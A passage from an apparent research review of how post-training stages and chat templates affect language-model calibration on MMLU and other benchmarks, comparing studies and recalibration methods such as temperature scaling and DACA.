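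| ECE on MMLU | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template | Template's share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 57% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 24% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 16% |

On average, tuning added 0.131 to ECE and the template added another 0.027, which is 17% of the total rise. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that post-training is the main cause and the template makes it worse. But the template's share differs greatly between model families, and it accounts for about half of the rise in the Llama models. Part of that difference comes from the ceiling on ECE. Gemma 3 4B got 58.1% of its answers right, so its ECE could hardly exceed 0.42, which left little room for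 the template to raise it further.

Fifteen of the eighteen accuracies the paper reports for this test are multiples of 1/285, which suggests that the test used only 285 questions, five from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. With so few questions, a change of 0.02 is hard to tell from chance, but the increases of about 0.2 and 0.3 that tuning caused in the smallest Qwen and Gemma models are too large to be chance. The paper describes scoring all four options, but its values fit ordinary ECE on the chosen option. A model that was certain of every answer and right 58% of the time would score about 0.21 over all four options, half of what the paper reports for Gemma 3 4B.

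The paper's title refers to its second finding, which the researchers call an ownership bias. They gave a model a question and a candidate answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. In one version the answer appeared in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, and in the other it appeared in the user's turn. They did this for every option of each question. Average confidence was higher for the model's "own" answers by 16 percentage points when measured by the probability of the word "true", by 18 when the model wrote a percentage, and by 27 when it chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high". The bias is the reverse of sycophancy, which would make a model more confident in what the user said.

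The proposed remedy is to move the model's answer into the user's message before asking about it, which needs no retraining. This lowered ECE on MMLU by an average of 0.098, 0.179 and 0.261 with the three methods. It also lowered ECE on GSM8K, on TruthfulQA and on a version of MMLU without listed options. In OpenAI's GPT-5.2, it lowered ECE by between 0.077 and 0.113.

The remedy may work mostly by lowering confidence in general. A model's confidences in the four options of one question should add up to 100%, but the average totals ranged from 198% to 315% for the assistant's answers and from 135% to 243% for the user's. Since three of the four options are wrong, almost any general reduction would improve the score. The answer's position was also not the only change, because one written-percentage prompt referred to "your answer" and the other to "the answer".

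*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a position paper, cites the ownership bias as part of the reason post-training harms calibration. This stretches the finding, which concerns a second question about an answer the model has already seen. In the usual test, the experimenter reads the letter probabilities before there is any answer, so the bias can't explain the rise in ECE in the table above. We can also learn little from it about the separate effects of SFT and preference optimization, since each tuned model had been through its developer's whole pipeline.

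### Weights or template?

Huang and colleagues ran a similar test on their 22,267 factual questions, but their counts of confident errors don't support their claim that changes in the weights account for most of the overconfidence.

| Confident errors | Base | Tuned, with template | Tuned, without template | Template's share of added errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 49% |
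| LLaMA 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 85% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 66% |

For Mistral, tuning with the template added 1,567 confident errors, and 766 of them disappeared when the template was removed. The weights alone account for only about half of the added errors in Mistral and for much less in the other two models. Huang and colleagues base their conclusion on a comparison of the tuned models without their templates to the base models, in which confident errors increased by factors of 13.7, 6.0 and 4.1. This comparison shows that the weights matter, but not that they matter more than the template. In LLaMA 3, the template multiplied the count by a further 5.9, about as much as the weights did.

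The test also doesn't isolate the template. According to the paper, the tuned models without a template received the same prompt as the base models, but the prompts it prints differ. The base model's prompt had an instruction to answer with only the entity's name, followed by two solved questions. The prompt for the tuned model without a template had only the new question. The template version kept the instruction but not the examples. So removing the template also removed the instruction, and a chat model without it may answer in a full sentence. As with Zephyr's SFT model, the extra words would then hide some confident errors, which would make the template's share too large.

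The counts are also uncertain. The tuned Qwen3 8B has 1,768 confident errors in the paper's main comparison and 924 in this one, although both use the same chat model and questions. A better test would give the tuned model all the base model's instructions and examples, once inside the template and once outside it, and report answer lengths.

Even a perfect test would not show the chat template and training to be independent causes. A base model has learned no particular response to the template's markers, and a chat model responds to them only because of its training. A model may have learned to be assertive inside the template and to behave more like a base model outside it. The "template effect" would then be an effect of training that appears only when the markers are present.

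If a study switches from a plain prompt to a template after testing the base model, any effect of the switch on calibration would be attributed to SFT. The switch would change DPO's share only if DPO had strengthened the model's response to the template, which is possible because developers usually wrap preference pairs in the template too. Testing all checkpoints with both prompts would show how much the template contributes at each stage.

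He et al. come closest to such a check. They rewrote their MMLU questions as conversations and found that, with five solved examples in the prompt, accuracy and ECE were about the same as with plain prompts. Without examples, the chat models were underconfident when the answer was a bare letter and overconfident when it followed a parenthesis, which suggests that the conversational format mainly changed how the models began their replies. These were Vicuna and Llama 2 chat models, not the checkpoints of a ladder. On this evidence, the template is a large source of disagreement only in tests without examples.

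### Why one study found no harm from PPO

The AlpacaFarm series of models comes closest to repeating the PPO experiment by Zhu and colleagues. Both started from the original 7-billion-parameter Llama model, tuned it on Alpaca-style data of similar size and then applied PPO. In the AlpacaFarm models, confidence on MMLU rose again during PPO, while Zhu and colleagues found no significant rise in ECE.

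The ceiling on ECE can explain only part of this. PPO started from a model that SFT on Alpaca had already sharpened, but the charts from Zhu and colleagues don't give the values needed to calculate how much further its ECE could rise. In the later study by Huang, Lu and colleagues, Mistral 7B had an accuracy of 54.4% after SFT on Alpaca, and its ECE of 0.234 was about half the maximum of 0.456 at that accuracy. If the older Llama model was similar, PPO could still have made calibration on MMLU much worse.

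The two studies probably differ more because of the PPO stage than because of SFT, since AlpacaFarm used the same kind of SFT data and its PPO stage still raised confidence. Zhu and colleagues ran PPO with LoRA and a very low learning rate. They also trained their reward model on GPT-4's rankings, whereas AlpacaFarm's checkpoint, judging by its name, was trained with human preferences. SFT may still have limited PPO in their study by making the model's responses to the Alpaca instructions more uniform, which would leave little variation for PPO to act on when it reused those instructions.

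The studies also use different measures. He and colleagues report a rise in confidence, while Zhu and colleagues report a stable ECE. Both results could be right if PPO made the AlpacaFarm model more accurate as well as more confident, but they are still hard to reconcile with a general claim that PPO doesn't change confidence.

### The main studies compared

In the table, "bundled" means that a study compared models only before and after all of post-training. "Parallel" means that a study trained the same starting model separately with each method.

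| Study | Models | Stages | Confidence | Task | What it blames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | bundled | answer letter | MMLU | post-training |
| Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA 7B | separated: SFT, PPO | next token or answer letter | web text, Wikipedia names, MMLU | SFT |
| He and colleagues | AlpacaFarm, Zephyr | separated: SFT, then PPO or DPO | answer letter | MMLU | both stages for AlpacaFarm, DPO for Zephyr |
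| Oh and Hwang | six families of open models | bundled | option text or letter | five multiple-choice benchmarks | alignment as a whole |
| Leng and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | separated: SFT, PPO | written figure | six question sets | the reward model used in PPO |
| Xiao and colleagues | Tulu 3, OLMo 2, Mistral, Vicuna | mostly bundled | answer letter | multiple-choice exams | preference collapse |
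| Slocum and colleagues | Zephyr's SFT model | separated: DPO after SFT | answer letter | MMLU, TruthfulQA | the KL term in preference optimization |
| Huang, Lu and colleagues | Gemma 2, Mistral, Llama 3.1 | SFT only | answer letter | MMLU in 42 languages | SFT |
| Huang and colleagues | Zephyr, Tulu 3 | separated: SFT, DPO, RLVR (Tulu 3 only) | mean token probability | factual questions | every stage, with DPO as an amplifier |
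| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Llama 3.1, Qwen3, Gemma 3 | bundled | answer letter, then confidence on request | mainly MMLU | post-training, with a smaller part for the template |
| *Know When You're Wrong* | Qwen3 4B chat model | parallel: SFT, DPO, GRPO | label, or "Yes" to a question about the answer | the seven tasks used in training | DPO and GRPO |
| Yaldiz and colleagues | Qwen3 chat models | parallel: SFT, GRPO | decision token, after reasoning for GRPO | multiple choice, content moderation | RLVR |

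Only four of these studies (Zhu et al., He et al., Slocum et al., and Huang et al.) separate SFT from preference optimization and measure token-level confidence on unseen tasks. In three of them, preference optimization made the model more confident or less calibrated, and the exception had the lightest preference stage. The four agree much less about SFT, whose effect ranges from no visible change when measured on Zephyr's answer letters to nearly all of the damage to calibration in LLaMA tuned on Alpaca.

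## Can the lost calibration be recovered, and what does that show about the cause?

The simplest repair for an overconfident model is temperature scaling, which divides all its logits by one fitted number, τ. This raises the odds between any two answers to the power 1/τ without changing which answer ranks first, so accuracy stays the same. With two options and τ = 2, a confidence of 0.9 falls to 0.75. Researchers usually choose τ by minimizing either log loss or ECE on questions with known answers.

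How well temperature scaling works is evidence about what post-training did. Setting τ = 2 would exactly undo training that had only doubled every logit, but no single temperature could undo training that had doubled the logits on some questions and left others alone. Suppose a base model has a calibrated confidence of 0.75 on two kinds of two-option question, and training raises it to 0.9 on one kind only. A temperature of 2 restores 0.75 on that kind but lowers the confidence on the other to 0.63.

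A large calibration error after scaling suggests that training did more than sharpen the probabilities evenly. A small error is weaker evidence that training only sharpened them, because a model with the same confidence in every answer can also reach an ECE of zero after scaling. The Brier score helps detect such a model.

### One temperature for each stage of Tulu 3

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, fitted temperatures to all three tuned checkpoints of the Tulu 3 ladder. Their method, Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), needs no correct answers, because it uses the base model's probabilities instead:

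1. Put the same unlabeled questions to the base model and the tuned model.
2. Keep only the questions on which both choose the same option.
3. On those, find the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's:

$$\tau^* = \arg\min_{\tau>0} \sum_{x:\ \text{same answer}} \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{base}}(x)\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(z_{\text{tuned}}(x)/\tau)\bigr),$$

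where *z*<sub>tuned</sub> are the tuned model's logits for the options.

When the two models give the same answer, a confidence calibrated for one is calibrated for the other. When they disagree, the base model's confidence applies to its own answer, not the tuned model's. For example, the models might disagree on 20% of questions, with the base model right on 30% of those and the tuned model on 50%. Matching the tuned model's average confidence over all questions to that of a calibrated base model would then leave the tuned model underconfident by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

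Disagreements between the base and tuned models also push the fitted temperature up, because the base model gives the tuned model's choice a low probability. Luo and colleagues state that the best temperature for a question with *k* options is infinite whenever that probability is below 1/*k*. The claim holds for two options but not always for four. For example, if the tuned model's logits are 3, 2.9, 0 and 0, and the base model's probabilities are 0.2, 0.7, 0.05 and 0.05, the best temperature is about 1.4. In their test on the chat model Yi-1.5-9B, though, the temperature fitted to disagreements kept rising.

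They fitted each temperature on 30% of a set of MedMCQA questions and tested it on the other 70%.

| Tulu 3 8B on MedMCQA | ECE before | ECE after DACA | Brier score before | Brier score after DACA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.149 | 0.046 | 0.237 | 0.213 |
| SFT and DPO | 0.251 | 0.054 | 0.282 | 0.212 |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 0.252 | 0.060 | 0.282 | 0.212 |

The first column gives the ECE at successive stages of one lineage, which Huang and colleagues' ladder table does not include. DPO added 0.10 to the ECE, close to the rough estimate from combining two other studies. RLVR added almost nothing, although it had increased confident errors on factual questions.

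Fitting one temperature per checkpoint removed nearly all the calibration error that DPO added. The gap in ECE between the SFT and DPO models shrank from 0.10 to less than 0.01, and their Brier scores became almost identical. If DPO had made the model much worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, its Brier score would have stayed higher after scaling. A small gain in accuracy could hide a small loss in this ability, but DPO seems to have mostly sharpened these probabilities.

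The stage-by-stage comparison doesn't include the base model, so it doesn't show how much SFT added to the ECE. Luo and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.095 for the Llama 3 8B base model on MedMCQA. If the Llama 3.1 base model has a similar ECE, SFT added about 0.05, half as much as DPO. They do not list the fitted temperatures by stage, which would measure the sharpening directly.

Their results on other chat models support the same conclusion. On MedMCQA, DACA lowered the ECE of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct from 0.218 to 0.039, while a temperature fitted with correct answers gave 0.041. DACA also lowered GPT-4o's ECE from 0.212 to 0.070 using the base version of Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller model from another company. More flexible corrections did no better than a single temperature. For Llama 3 70B Instruct, ECE was 0.036 with one temperature fitted to correct answers, 0.039 with a separate scale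 for each letter, and 0.038 with a full matrix mixing the letters' logits. If training had consistently favored particular letters, the more flexible corrections should have helped.

Sensitivity to option order complicates this picture. Averaging each question's probabilities over different orders of the options, without temperature scaling, lowered the Tulu model's ECE from 0.149 to 0.075 after SFT and from 0.251 to 0.156 after DPO. Averaging can lower confidence only if the probabilities depend on the order, so some of the excess confidence was in answers the model favored partly because of their position, though sharpening would also amplify a small position bias.

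### Does a temperature carry over to new questions?

Xiao and colleagues had less success with temperature scaling. They used another 3,000 questions from their exam mix for calibration and held out ARC-Challenge. The table also includes their own method, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT).

| ECE | Mix: untreated | Mix: temperature | Mix: CFT | ARC: untreated | ARC: temperature | ARC: CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
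| Tulu 3 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |

On the mixed questions, more than half of Tulu's error remained after temperature scaling, whereas DACA removed about three quarters of the error on MedMCQA alone. The mix may explain the difference, because a single temperature can't fully correct a model that is more overconfident on medical questions than on elementary science. If so, the sharpening was uneven across tasks. The two groups also fitted their temperatures differently, so the comparison is loose.

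Temperature scaling barely helped OLMo 2 on ARC, reducing its classwise calibration error only from 0.133 to 0.120. The model's probabilities seem to be skewed toward particular answer letters, which temperature scaling can't correct because it treats all letters alike. The miscalibration was therefore probably not simple sharpening.

Vicuna, which was almost certainly trained only with SFT, recovered best on ARC, losing about three quarters of its calibration error. This fits the view that SFT mostly sharpens the model's probabilities and DPO does something more, but the Tulu ladder on MedMCQA suggests otherwise. Vicuna also comes from a different lineage, which may explain some of the difference.

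### Repair by further supervised training

The CFT in this table is ordinary supervised training. The model trained on the 3,000 questions for five epochs with the loss −log π(*y* | *x*), where *y* is the correct letter. Xiao and colleagues also designed a penalty on calibration error, but found that it made little difference here and left it out.

CFT lowered ECE for all four models on both the mixed questions and ARC, and raised accuracy on the mixed questions by one to four percentage points. The supervised loss is therefore not harmful in itself. Results from the studies that trained Qwen3 models on answer labels are consistent with this.

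ARC has the same form as the training questions, though, and OpenBookQA is also school science, so the results don't show that CFT would calibrate a model's free-form answers. Temperature scaling also had lower classwise error than CFT for all four models on the mixed questions (0.034 against 0.058 for Tulu). According to the paper's appendix, the plots for individual letters stray from the diagonal in different directions after CFT, so the errors cancel when the letters are pooled.

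CFT left the models' learned preferences largely in place. Tulu gave the preferred response in an UltraFeedback pair the higher probability in 73.0% of pairs before CFT and 74.6% after, and GPT-4 judged the two versions' responses about equally good. The share of pairs doesn't measure how strongly the model preferred one response, so preference collapse could have shrunk without changing it. Still, a model can prefer the responses that judges liked without being poorly calibrated on answer letters. CFT works on a finished model, whereas Soft Preference Learning and the bounded version of DPO change the preference stage.

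An ablation shows that supervised training can also make a model overconfident. When the loss covered the text of the question and options as well as the answer letter, Tulu's accuracy on the mixed questions rose from 62.3% to 89.6% and its ECE was 0.088. That is less than half the untreated model's ECE, but close to the 0.104 that a model with this accuracy would have if it were always fully confident, so Tulu's average confidence must have been about 0.98. When Xiao and colleagues then added their calibration penalty at the weight they recommend, ECE did not improve (0.090) and accuracy fell to 83.4%. A larger weight reduced ECE to 0.018 but also reduced accuracy to 43.7%.

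The jump in accuracy is suspicious because, with the recommended penalty, the model gained 21 points on the mixed questions but only 2 on ARC. It may have memorized material that the training and test questions share, which would also explain why it was nearly certain of its answers.

Xiao and colleagues distinguish two regimes, separated by the accuracy of the most accurate model that could have an ECE of zero. Below that threshold, in the calibratable regime, training can bring a model's ECE to zero without losing accuracy. Above it, in the non-calibratable regime, any further gain in accuracy worsens calibration. They place preference-trained models in the calibratable regime and models trained on the question text in the non-calibratable one. Nobody knows where the threshold lies, and they leave finding it to future work. The regimes are better understood as a description of what fine-tuning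 can achieve in practice than as a mathematical limit, since a model of any accuracy could reach an ECE of zero by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy.

### Can tuned models still tell right answers from wrong ones?

All these repairs concern how high the confidence is. Huang and colleagues tested a separate property, whether confidence is still higher for right answers than for wrong ones. They used semantic entropy, a measure that Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023. The experimenter samples several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning, and computes the entropy of the group sizes. For ten answers, the entropy is 0 if they all mean the same and 1.03 if they split into groups of five, three and two. High semantic entropy should indicate a doubtful answer.

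Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models, but only 0.51, about chance, in the tuned versions. For 68.4% of the tuned models' confident errors, repeated sampling kept producing the same false name. This suggests that post-training did more than sharpen the models' output distributions, because sharpening alone should leave doubtful answers more doubtful than the rest.

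But extreme sharpening could produce the same numbers. Suppose a base model gives its favorite of two answers a probability of 0.80 on questions it gets right and 0.65 on questions it gets wrong. With ten samples per question, semantic entropy then has an AUROC of about 0.76. If training raises the odds to the tenth power, the two probabilities become 0.999999 and 0.998. Nearly every set of ten samples is then unanimous, and AUROC drops to 0.51, even though a temperature of 10 would restore the original probabilities exactly. The sampling method that Huang and colleagues describe makes this more likely, because it discards the least likely tokens once the others cover 90% of the probability. A token with a probability above 0.9 is therefore always chosen.

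Their test of an entropy threshold on Llama 3 8B Instruct is harder to explain by sharpening. Uniform sharpening would leave the ranking of answers by entropy mostly intact, so a threshold should still work. Among answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, they rejected those with the highest entropy while keeping at least 97% of the right ones. This removed only 4.8% of the confident errors, compared with about 3% for rejecting answers at random. But the test covers only answers that were already very confident, which leaves little variation in entropy to rank them by, and it has no base model for comparison.

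Recalibration also can't supply missing facts. Adjusting the temperature can lower a model's confidence in a false name, but the model still gives that name as its answer. When tuned models made confident errors, the first token of the correct name was their top choice in only 3.8% of cases and ranked below fiftieth in more than 35%. The top-choice rate was almost the same in base models (4.1%), so post-training probably hadn't hidden an answer that the base model knew.

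The semantic-entropy comparison is between base and fully tuned models, so it doesn't show whether SFT or preference optimization caused the drop. Measuring semantic entropy at each Tulu 3 training stage, before and after dividing the logits by a fitted temperature, would show which stage caused the drop and whether it was only sharpening, in which case AUROC would recover after scaling. If AUROC didn't recover, the stage where it fell changed which answers the model is sure of.
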